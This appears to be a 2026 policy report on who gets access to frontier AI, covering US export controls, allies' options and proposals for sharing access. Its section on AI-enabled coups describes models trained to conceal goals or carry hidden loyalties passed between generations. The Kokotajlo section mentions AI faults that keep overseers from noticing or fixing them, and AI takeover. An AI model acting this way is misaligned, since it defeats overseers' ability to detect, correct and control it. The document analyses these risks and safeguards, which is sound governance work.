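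He also expected Washington to use access as leverage. The Trump administration tends to combine issues in negotiations, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, wrote that Trump had unusual leverage at the alliance's July meeting in Ankara because his government decides which allies may use the strongest cyber models. But there is no public evidence that Trump traded access to Mythos for a concession, and the June order came without any demand on other countries.

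American politics could also widen access. Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman behind the FRONTIER Act, told an Australian newspaper that the United States should not have withheld Mythos from its partners in Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. She wants them to have priority access, and her party won a majority in the November elections. Allies that gained priority this way could lose it after the next election.

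### Rules that rank countries and buyers

The United States has tried to rank foreign countries in a published rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced on 13 January 2025, covered advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. It sorted the world into three tiers:

- The United States and a group of close allies could trade chips and weights among themselves without a licence for each shipment.
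- Most other countries could import chips up to a national quota. Officials would normally approve applications below the quota and refuse those above it.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect a refusal for any quantity.

The rule also limited where an approved American cloud company could put its chips. According to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), a release from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the company had to keep at least 50 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and at least 75 per cent in the United States and allied countries. It could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million chips could send up to 250,000 to the middle tier but no more than 70,000 to a single country there, such as India, so it would need at least four countries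 to use its full allowance.

The controls on weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. They exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since restricting a model does little when anyone can download one at least as capable. The rule did not control ordinary use, so a customer in the middle tier could still send requests to a model running in the United States.

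The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the administration said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with the countries it ranked below the closest allies. A new rule formally repealed the old one only on 19 November 2026 and also removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

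The repeal of the Diffusion Rule makes American policy harder for allies to predict. Under the rule, a close ally knew its tier and could plan around it. Allies had no warning of Lutnick's letter in June, and he or a successor could send another without changing any published rule.

Several other measures rank buyers instead of countries. The GAIN Act, a proposal in Congress, would have given American buyers the right of first refusal on American chips. By May 2026, Leicht described it as a past proposal whose logic might return. A narrower version already applies to sales to China. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number it ships to customers in the United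 States, and requires that American customers not face shortages.

The November 2026 rule goes further by covering remote use of chips as well as shipments. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is very little for a frontier developer, so the rule is aimed at any serious training or large-scale use.

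The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there might pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers with American headquarters. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Access in the United Arab Emirates also depends on the buyer. The United States moved the country into a more favourable group in July, but only approved entities there can get AI chips on the easier terms, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

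| Measure | What it controls | Who comes first | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chips and closed weights | The United States and close allies | Never enforced, formally repealed |
| GAIN Act proposal | Chips | American buyers | Not in force |
| January 2026 rule on China | Chips such as the H200 | Customers in the United States | In force |
| June 2026 order | Use of two Anthropic models | Americans | Eased in stages |
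| November 2026 rule | Chips and remote use of them | Companies with American headquarters, in five countries | In force, open to comments until January 2027 |

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. The programme can help a country buy such a package, but it gives the buyer no right to keep using the models if a later order forbids it.

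### Hosting data centres in return for access

Leicht thinks American allies should offer something that AI developers need. A country could give an American company cheap or guaranteed electricity for a data centre in return for a contract to supply the country with the company's best models at all times. If the company broke the contract, the country could cut the power, and the company would lose the use of an expensive data centre. If the US government forbade access, it would anger American companies with money at stake.

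After the June order, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Anthropic has considered Australia and a few other countries as a second location for data centres that train its models. A training centre brings investment but doesn't serve customers, so Australia would have to negotiate for access separately.

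Such a contract protects a country against a developer that would prefer to sell its capacity elsewhere. It offers much less protection against the US government, because a company threatened with criminal penalties will obey a US order to cut off service and pay any damages. According to RUSI, Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. But an American court could do little to help, because its power to review export controls is limited.

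If Washington did forbid access, the country would still control the land and the electricity, and might persuade the owner to run an open-weight model on the chips instead. The November rule doesn't seem to prevent a data centre from running such a model for local users. But the controls can still apply after chips are installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the operator would need new authorisation before providing that much computing power to Chinese companies.

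A host country's threat to cut power to a developer's data centre would carry more weight during a takeoff, when customers and researchers would be competing for every chip. But the data centre would have to be running already. If it takes 18 months to build and AI advances at ten times its 2024 pace, the developer will make 15 years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the host can make that threat.

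### Building a model alone or with others

The June shutdown strengthened the case for countries to train their own models, because a foreign order can't cut off access to them. RUSI describes an EU package to support European AI tools and the infrastructure behind them. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to build what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. Projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Sarvam in India focus more on local languages and needs than on matching the most capable models.

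Building a frontier model outside the United States would be very expensive. Only one of the 64 leading language models is European. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, Keynes cites an estimate of about €800 billion over three years for a European frontier model and suggests the idea is unrealistic. The estimate looks high next to the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though Anthropic rents much of what Europe would have to build. Most countries could not afford even a fraction of €800 billion.

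If Washington cut off access to American models, a national model would keep running on the hardware its owners already had. But they would need new chips to train a successor, and American export rules cover most advanced chips. In a takeoff, a country with its own model but no new chips would stay at roughly the same level while the leader advanced. Leicht doubts that these countries can build frontier systems today, but he wants them to keep enough expertise to have a fallback.

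Several countries could share the cost. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law at HEC Paris, argues in IEP Bocconi's *How AI Will Reshape European Politics* (2026) that Canada, Japan and South Korea depend on foreign technology as the EU does, and that they could form alliances that also protect supply chains. These countries have some leverage because the American AI industry relies on Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips and Japanese materials. They could jointly threaten to withhold these supplies in response to an American ban, though doing so would hurt their own industries as well as the American one. If each member held a copy of a jointly trained model's weights, no single government could switch the model off for the others.

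Agreement takes time, however. Shortly before 1 December, the EU had spent months getting one American model to one of its agencies. On that date, EU digital ministers called for more international cooperation on AI safety, and Hungary proposed requiring independent evaluators to be present in frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Neither proposal would give Europeans access to a model.

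The EU can also put pressure on developers through its laws. The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's cyberattacks, and it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Alemanno thinks that American pressure had made the EU timid about enforcing its digital rules and the November elections have weakened that pressure. A fine can make a developer more cooperative, but the developer would still have to obey an American export order.

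### Chinese open-weight models

For most countries, the cheapest way to protect against an American ban is to download a Chinese model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. RUSI reports that Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI expects American restrictions to lead more developing countries to adopt Chinese models, because a public service should not depend on a model that someone can withdraw overnight.

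Users who have downloaded a model's weights can keep running it whatever the US government decides, provided they have the hardware. These models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters more for staying ahead of attackers than for translation.

The White House framework does not restrict open-weight models, but the administration has considered other ways to discourage the use of Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists several that were undecided in August. American companies might have to guarantee the security of any Chinese model they host and accept liability for breaches. The Commerce Department could also put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. Measures like these would mainly affect users in the United States. A ministry in Kenya could keep running Qwen on its own computers,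 but if it rented an American cloud service, it might have to move the model elsewhere.

China could impose restrictions of its own. It did not stop Moonshot and Alibaba from offering these models worldwide, and their wide use abroad gives it influence. But it has controlled exports of some algorithms since 2020, when it added personalised recommendation technology to its control list during the dispute over TikTok. It could use similar controls to keep a new model's weights in the country. Users abroad would keep the versions they had already downloaded but would get no newer ones.

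A Chinese developer might also stop publishing its models without being told to. Companies that are behind gain users and influence by giving their models away. One that came close to the lead in a takeoff would have the same reason as OpenBrain to keep its best model for its own research. Countries that had relied on free Chinese models would then have to ask the Chinese government for access, as well as the American government.

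## What sole access would let a small group do

In 2026, people without access to the strongest models could still use others that were only some months behind. In a takeoff, one small group might have a capability that nobody else comes close to. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how company executives, a head of state or military officers in that position might overthrow the government, even in an established democracy.

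The report is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. Such AI would also control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No model could do all of this in 2026, so the analysis is a forecast.

### Obedient AI, hidden loyalties and sole access

One danger is AI workers that obey only an institution's leader. An army might buy robot soldiers in a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude similarly left open who decides what is lawful.

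A developer could also build AI that appears to serve its owner but is secretly loyal to somebody else. Researchers have already deliberately trained models to conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues still considered such deception basic and easy to discover. They fear that an executive could later order each generation of models to pass a better-hidden loyalty on to the next, until one of them runs military equipment, though this is conjecture.

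Sole access to a decisive capability is dangerous in itself, and it also makes it easier to build an obedient army or give AI systems hidden loyalties. A president with the only first-rate AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient robots into the army. An executive with far better AI than any auditor has could hide a loyalty in an AI system where no auditor would find it.

### From sole access to a seizure of power

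Even dictators have always needed soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, strike or leak a plan. But plotters don't need everyone's cooperation. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

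AI workers could remove most of this need. The report estimates that by 2030 a company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI as capable as a person. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so the copies could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This estimate assumes that AI comes to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Evidence from 2026 shows only the beginning of this change. AI does a large part of Anthropic's research, but people still direct it, and no army could replace most of its soldiers with robots.

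Rising training costs reduce the number of companies that can compete, and a takeoff could widen the lead of the first company to automate its research. That company could use its advantage to buy more chips, sabotage competitors, or lobby for rules that hold them back. Rivals and governments would have little time to react, if they knew about the lead at all.

Access could also narrow inside the company. Many researchers now need the best model for their work, but they would no longer need it if AI took over the research. The company could then restrict the model to a few people, citing safety. Its chief executive might demand an exemption from monitoring on productivity grounds, and direct more of the hardware to private projects.

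The restricted launch of Mythos Preview is a partial precedent for sole access. But several companies had comparable models in 2026, and nobody has shown that a takeoff would leave only one company ahead.

It is also unclear how large a lead would be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War as a benchmark in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If AI made military technology advance ten times as fast, a lead of two to three years would open a gap of that size. At that rate, a four-month lead would be worth just over three years of ordinary progress. It would match the Gulf War gap only if technology advanced at least 60 times faster than the ordinary pace.

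Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive anyway, because superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces before anyone had built new weapons. The comparison with tanks doesn't rule that out, but it suggests that a group with a short lead would have to rely on software, since factories take time to build.

Forethought describes several ways to turn a lead in AI into power. Plotters could hack an army's robots, disable some and command the rest. They could secretly build a private force in automated factories, where there would be no human workers to report them. Or they could use AI to plan a conventional coup, or to help a president win elections, exploit legal loopholes and gradually remove the checks on his power. Hacking robots would work only against an army that already depends on them, and building a secret force would take materials and electricity that outsiders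 might notice. Political advice requires the least new equipment, but Forethought concedes that nobody knows how far AI can surpass people at politics.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an essay written a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, argues that the model already makes some routes to a coup more plausible because fewer people would have to cooperate to disrupt chosen targets. A commenter on the essay guessed that the most exposed countries have weak governments, digital infrastructure that depends on a few critical points, and poor civilian control of the army. Such governments also have no ties to frontier developers, so they are unlikely to be among the defenders who get early access.

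### Spreading access and limiting its use

Some of the report's remedies spread access so that no group has sole access to a capability. How widely to spread access depends on what the capability can do.

| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Wide use is mostly beneficial, while one user alone could gain an overwhelming advantage |
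| Breaking into computer systems | People who secure critical systems, then a wider group | Defenders can repair flaws first |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and public safety institutes | They can look for hidden loyalties |
| Weapons design | Few users, overseen by several government bodies | Wide access is dangerous, and so is control by one person |

For general skills such as strategy, the report recommends giving trusted outsiders the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. Outsiders who can't have this access should at least see the records of how others use the capability. Even with equal access, executives would keep a large advantage over legislators if the executives had most of the inference compute.

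Other remedies would limit what any user may do, regardless of how many people have access. Developers would train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or build a hidden loyalty into an AI system. Reviewers would check usage records across many sessions, because a plot can look like ordinary lobbying or security work in a single session. Armies would buy AI from several developers and divide command of their robots, so that no one person controlled enough robots to stage a coup.

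Such limits are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may both claim to be acting lawfully, and the AI would have to choose between them. If developers let a committee settle every unclear case, the committee could stage the coup. The report recommends testing models on a huge number of strange cases beforehand, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Developers would need to both share access and limit what the systems can be used for. Without limits, terrorists could use a shared system to design weapons, and without shared access, everyone would depend on the person able to lift the limits.

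### Why leaders need the same restrictions as other users

A company can create sole access just by exempting its chief executive from a ban on using the unrestricted version of a model. The chief executive then has abilities that nobody else has. Forethought therefore wants security that works even against the most senior insiders, who may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them.

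The developer could require several people to approve each use of an unrestricted model and keep a record of what users did with it. Separate teams could control the stages of training, and several people could review all the code. Right after training, the developer could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and store copies in several places. If anyone later altered the weights, their fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty inserted during training, so auditors would also have to inspect the training data and code.

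These measures slow down researchers, who often retrain models in ways that can remove safeguards. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader asked why developers train unrestricted models at all. Someone replied, agreeing that they might not have to, and said they could make such a version only for particular safety tests and delete its weights afterwards.

A determined leader could abolish many of these restrictions. Davidson and colleagues answer that some would be hard to remove. For example, a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. They also expect many potential plotters to be opportunists who would never try without an easy chance. Since nobody knows who will end up with the strongest AI, even powerful people have a reason to support restrictions in advance. That reason would fade in a takeoff once the leader of one project could see that their project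 was winning, so the restrictions would have to be in place before then.

Another reader of the report worried that politicians who took the warning seriously would install allies to supervise AI companies. The reply was that only one small group can win such a contest and that allies can turn on each other, so nearly everyone is better off working together to prevent coups. The reader agreed but pointed out that the Cold War powers kept supporting dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

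### The case for narrow access

Each additional user of a dangerous model might misuse it or lose control of their account. For some capabilities, one such failure could cause irreversible harm. Aschenbrenner suggests that North Korea's biological weapons programme may be limited mainly by its small number of top scientists. Access to millions of AI scientists would remove that limit. If the programme then produced a contagious and lethal virus, the developer could not undo the harm by closing the account.

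A few sites are easier to defend than many, because a thief needs to find only one careless company. If a single project held the weights, the government could put its best security experts there, vet everyone who worked on it, and guard the buildings.

Competition can make developers less careful too. Aschenbrenner argues that a project with a two-year lead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, while one with a two-month lead would fear losing the race if it stopped at all. Sharing the strongest research models with competitors would shorten the lead that makes such a delay possible.

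A commenter on *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* argues that, even without a race, the world should make as few attempts as possible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task. The commenter compares each attempt to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls stand for safe systems and others for unsafe ones. The commenter reasons that an unsafe system would do more harm than an equally powerful safe one could prevent, because people die easily and give in to threats.

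In reply, a defender of several projects argued that one responsible company could rescue the rest. It might find a way to make AI reliably safe and share it, or prove that ordinary training methods produce AI that seeks power. With invented numbers, if every project has a 40 per cent chance of making its AI safe, and the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that things go well is:

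| Number of projects | If one success protects everyone | If one failure ruins everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 40% |
| Five | 1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92% | 0.4^5 ≈ 1% |

The projects would not really be independent, because companies copy each other's methods and mistakes. But the table shows how much depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. The person arguing for several projects expected one success to matter more for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors, and had seen little sign of them doing so.

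Some critics of the coup report think a human coup could be the lesser evil. They fear that AI systems will take power for themselves, and that competition between developers makes this more likely. If a human dictatorship were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and ended the competition, a higher risk of a coup would be worth accepting whenever each added percentage point reduced the risk of AI takeover by more than a tenth of a point.

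The replies in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion dispute this trade-off. They argue that a human coup can last only if the AI hands power back to the plotters. That would suggest the AI was under control and unlikely to take over anyway, so the coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody seized power. Plotters would also have to put AI in charge of weapons without the usual human checks, making an AI takeover easier. Audits and protection of the model weights, meanwhile, reduce both risks. But one reply conceded that merging all developers into a single project would probably increase the risk of a human coup and reduce the risk from uncontrolled AI.

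### Who notices mistakes in a secret project

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, argues that secrecy makes AI more dangerous. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that a company that builds AGI will hide it for months while using it to build something stronger. Its leaders would keep it secret because they feared a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. But they would probably tell the President, because he might otherwise believe a whistleblower and stop the project.

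Only a few dozen people would then check whether the AI was safe, and an equally small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo distinguishes faults that stay visible from faults that make the AI stop people from noticing and fixing them. One hidden fault could be catastrophic if a highly capable AI has enough access, and he expects at least a few such faults if the work is rushed and done mostly by AI.

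Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations before concluding that it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments about AGI, but with fewer calculations and more speculation, because no known laws predict what goals a training process will produce. Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was hidden from Congress.

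Kokotajlo once believed openness would make competitors race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He wants the public to know what the best internal models can do, and thousands of outside researchers to test them under close monitoring, without terrorists getting the weights. He estimates this openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models and the arguments for their safety.

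Concerns about theft and weapons are good reasons to guard the weights and restrict some uses, but they do not justify hiding a model's existence or its test results. This weakens the case for narrow access. Outside testing carries some risk, since a researcher could misuse an account. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack somewhat supports Kokotajlo's worry about small teams, since its three outside researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents.

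The first objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay is that publicity would not spread power, because whoever chooses the AI's goals has the power. The commenter argues that telling the President would simply give that power to him, and knows of no reliable way for all of humanity to choose the goals. This is a serious objection to the hope that openness will prevent a dictatorship, but it is a weaker objection to the argument that openness helps catch mistakes. An outside researcher who finds a hidden fault can help everyone, as long as somebody has the authority and the will to stop the project.

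### One national project or several

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series, he imagines the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He calls this mainly a prediction, but he also defends it. He thinks private executives should not command superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), just as they should not command a nuclear arsenal, because they might be able to use it to overthrow the government. He argues that constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance of AI companies collapsed in its first test.

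Aschenbrenner also doubts that a private company could withstand Chinese espionage without help from American intelligence agencies. He expects civilian uses to follow once the most dangerous period has passed, as Boeing's bombers led to its passenger jets. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, as of 21 May 2026, the companies had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner predicted, though some of his deadlines had not yet passed.

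Aschenbrenner's argument relies partly on generals who refuse illegal orders. That part is much weaker in a takeoff. He warns elsewhere in the series that a dictator's robot army would be perfectly obedient. Judges and legislators would remain, but they too depend on people to enforce their decisions. A government that replaced those people with obedient AI would lose much of Aschenbrenner's reason for trusting it more than a company.

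Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the options under three headings:

- **Concentration of power.** A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no need to sell its best models to keep its customers. It could let other companies adapt and sell its models, but it could also go back on that policy, whereas a company with rivals has to sell to survive.
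- **Racing.** American companies would stop racing each other, though teams inside the project might still compete. The United States could gain speed by pooling its computing power and lose it through bureaucracy. China might respond by merging its own developers.
- **Security.** The project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would attract more determined attacks. The government could also help several companies improve their security.

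The note describes itself as rough and calls it "very unclear" whether a single project would be better. Its best guess is that a single project would be worse, because of the concentration of power. It puts more weight on how well the arrangement is designed than on the number of projects. Having several projects would not rule out a coup, since the leader of any one of them could still attempt it.

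The size of the lead matters most. While several companies are within months of each other, each can examine the others' systems and offer customers an alternative, and a merger would end that check. If one company were about to pull years ahead, the check would disappear even without a merger. The choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one, and Aschenbrenner's case for an elected government would be much stronger.

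Who should have access also depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. If defenders can repair flaws and stop new weapons as fast as others can use them, wide access is fairly safe and prevents any group from dominating. If one attacker can do irreversible harm, fewer people should have the capability, however much power that gives them. The answer can differ between software and biology.

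Narrow access also requires good oversight. Inspectors must understand the model, see how the leaders use it, and be able to stop them. In 2026, companies still controlled much of what outside evaluators could see and publish, and the White House kept its own framework secret. Until oversight improves, the public would have to trust a single project's leaders with little means of checking on them.

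## Proposals for sharing access widely

A developer that pulled far ahead in a takeoff could share its model with everyone else in several ways, some of which would leave other people with little power. The broadest is to let people use the model for any task that the safeguards allow. A narrower option is to let them only ask the model for advice, which it may refuse to give on some subjects. The developer could also give people a share of computing power, meaning a certain amount of running time on whatever model it offers. It could pay them part of the income from the model, which they could spend only on what is for sale. It could also give them a vote on what the developer does, without any running time.

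Sharing income can't replace sharing access when capacity is limited. Suppose a developer sells 1,000 hours of its best model each month. Firms spend $9 million on them and town councils spend $1 million, so an hour costs $10,000 and the councils get 100 hours. If a dividend gives the councils another $1 million to spend, the price rises to $11,000 and they get about 182 hours, because there are still only 1,000 to buy. If the firms' budgets doubled too, the councils would still get only 100 hours. And if the developer stopped selling the model, a council facing a firm's AI-written planning application would have money but no comparable AI to check it with.

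Access to AI can't fully replace income, because someone who has lost a job can't pay the rent with tokens unless the developer lets people sell them.

### Advice for many people, without the dangerous knowledge

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it is not yet settled whether superintelligent AI will advise only the leaders of AI companies, a few influential groups in one country, or almost everyone. They want wide access, except to dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons. If only a small group had advice from superintelligent AI, other people would struggle to hold that group accountable. For a similar reason, Forethought's report on coups recommends spreading access to strategic advice.

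Developers would make most of the decisions, including how the adviser behaves. They could have it help a politician with any scheme for personal gain or only with plans that benefit others, and have it flatter users or challenge them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to settle these questions early, in the documents that set out how a model should behave, so that the same norms carry over to stronger models.

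Governments would decide whether their staff may use the advice. The paper noted in March 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best public models. Trump's June 2026 directive changed that, at least for American national security agencies.

The hardest part of sharing access widely is separating useful advice from dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's classifiers already do this roughly for biology and hacking. Politics is harder, because a campaign manager and a plotter may ask the same question about a rival's weaknesses. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that models could refuse to help with intensely power-seeking actions even when those are legal. That would stop some plots, but someone would have to decide where to draw the line between ordinary ambition and intense power-seeking.

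Publishing the weights would spread the advice most widely, but it would also spread the dangerous knowledge. The paper proposes no way to force a leading developer to keep offering advice. Its proposal depends on norms and on people in responsible positions who want to follow them.

### A share of computing power for everyone

In May 2024, Sam Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. TechSpot reported that Altman gave no further detail. In February 2025, he wrote in *Three Observations* that OpenAI was open to a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, though he thought making AI very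 cheap might work as well.

An equal share of AI capacity would be small. If a developer had capacity worth $80 billion a year at its own prices and gave a tenth of it to the world's 8 billion people, each person would get $1 worth a year. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, that buys 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 words. One person could do little with this, but a city of a million people could pool its shares and have $1 million worth of work done each year.

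Letting people resell their shares would help those who need money more than AI. But if most people sold to the same few companies, those companies would end up with nearly all the capacity again, and the scheme would become an income payment. A ban on resale would keep use spread out, but it would make the shares worth less to the poorest people.

Altman has not explained who would set the size of each person's share or which model it would cover. A developer could give everyone time on an old model while its own staff used the newest, and still claim to have kept its promise. Without a law requiring the scheme, the developer could also cancel it.

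Altman's plans for sharing have changed several times. *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposed taxing companies and land to spread the wealth that AI creates. By 2026 he preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities", as Weeks quotes him, and in April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth. Weeks objects that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes. This is a strong point, since a company could withdraw an offer to share but would still have to pay a tax. Other critics called OpenAI's April ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a "New Deal"* (Goldman, 2026).

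Sam Altman proposes to relieve the scarcity of AI by building more of it. In March 2026, he said that if there isn't enough, it "kind of goes to rich people" or society rations it by central planning, which he thinks almost always goes badly. Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* reports that he would rather "flood the market" and sell AI by the unit, like electricity. More supply would help people such as the writer James O'Malley, who describes himself as comfortably off but keeps running out of tokens. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026), he calls the shortage, with only a little exaggeration, one of the biggest problems in his life.

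But developers can't add supply within weeks. Altman himself said that companies have to commit to infrastructure years ahead, according to International Business Times' *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*. In a takeoff lasting months, supply would be limited by the chips already in place. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) also suggested that people may one day consider access to AI a fundamental human right. Such a right would require someone to have a duty to provide access even to people who can't pay, and selling metered access doesn't create that duty.

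In August 2026, Sam Altman said he worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026). Giving people a share of computing power would do little to prevent this unless they also had a say in how those companies are run.

### Shares in the developer

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people and states around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The model allows for one leading company or several. In his most detailed example, a single American company sells shares to foreigners, including governments that the US government regards as rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country.

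Shareholders would receive part of the profits and some votes. In Bostrom's illustration, three classes of share have equal claims on profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be limited to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, and the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders and other key parties.

Profits and control could then separate almost completely. If the company issued 1 billion shares with one vote and 10 million with 1,000 votes, the ordinary shareholders would get 99 per cent of the profits and

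1,000 / (1,000 + 10,000) ≈ 9%

of the votes (counted in millions). Bostrom wants both to be widely distributed, but the example shows how much depends on the company's charter.

The company would decide which products to develop, who may buy them and at what price, and the host government could block a product. Owning shares therefore does not give shareholders the right to use the model. Bostrom expects that the US government might restrict sales of the strongest AI abroad, and perhaps to its own citizens. Under the June 2026 order, foreign shareholders in Anthropic would have kept their shares but lost the use of Fable 5.

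People with no savings would get nothing directly. Bostrom accepts this but points out that the realistic alternative, a project run by the US government, would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings and 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake. The difference is small, and both distributions are extremely unequal. Taxes on the company and funds that buy shares for poor people could spread the gains more widely, but a government project could also send money abroad.

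Bostrom relies mainly on property law to make the promise hold. Politicians and wealthy families who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. Governments could commit in laws and treaties not to seize the company, and the company could place data centres in several countries.

He also describes a technical safeguard. Suppose nine countries each hold a secret key, and the company's American data centres run only while at least four of them keep sending signed messages. Stopping the data centres would then require at least six countries to stay silent. The US government would gain less by taking over the company, provided that it couldn't remove the mechanism.

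The main objection is that none of this restrains the company's own managers. If their AI could hack other countries or replace the people who enforce the law, a shareholder vote would be a weak defence. Bostrom replies that the arrangement also relies on governments regulating the company. He accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow in a fast takeoff, so officials might have to work inside the company or run it jointly with its managers. Those officials could notice a plot early, but they would also give the host government more control than foreign shareholders might like.

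Bostrom presents his model as an option to compare with others, without a high level of conviction. He says in a later preamble that the existing system is already an imperfect version of it. That makes it the easiest of the four proposals to start, though it does the least for a hospital that needs to use the AI model now.

### An international project modelled on Intelsat

States could also own the developer jointly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Members invested money and paid for their use of the network, and they received satellite service, technical information and a return on their investment.

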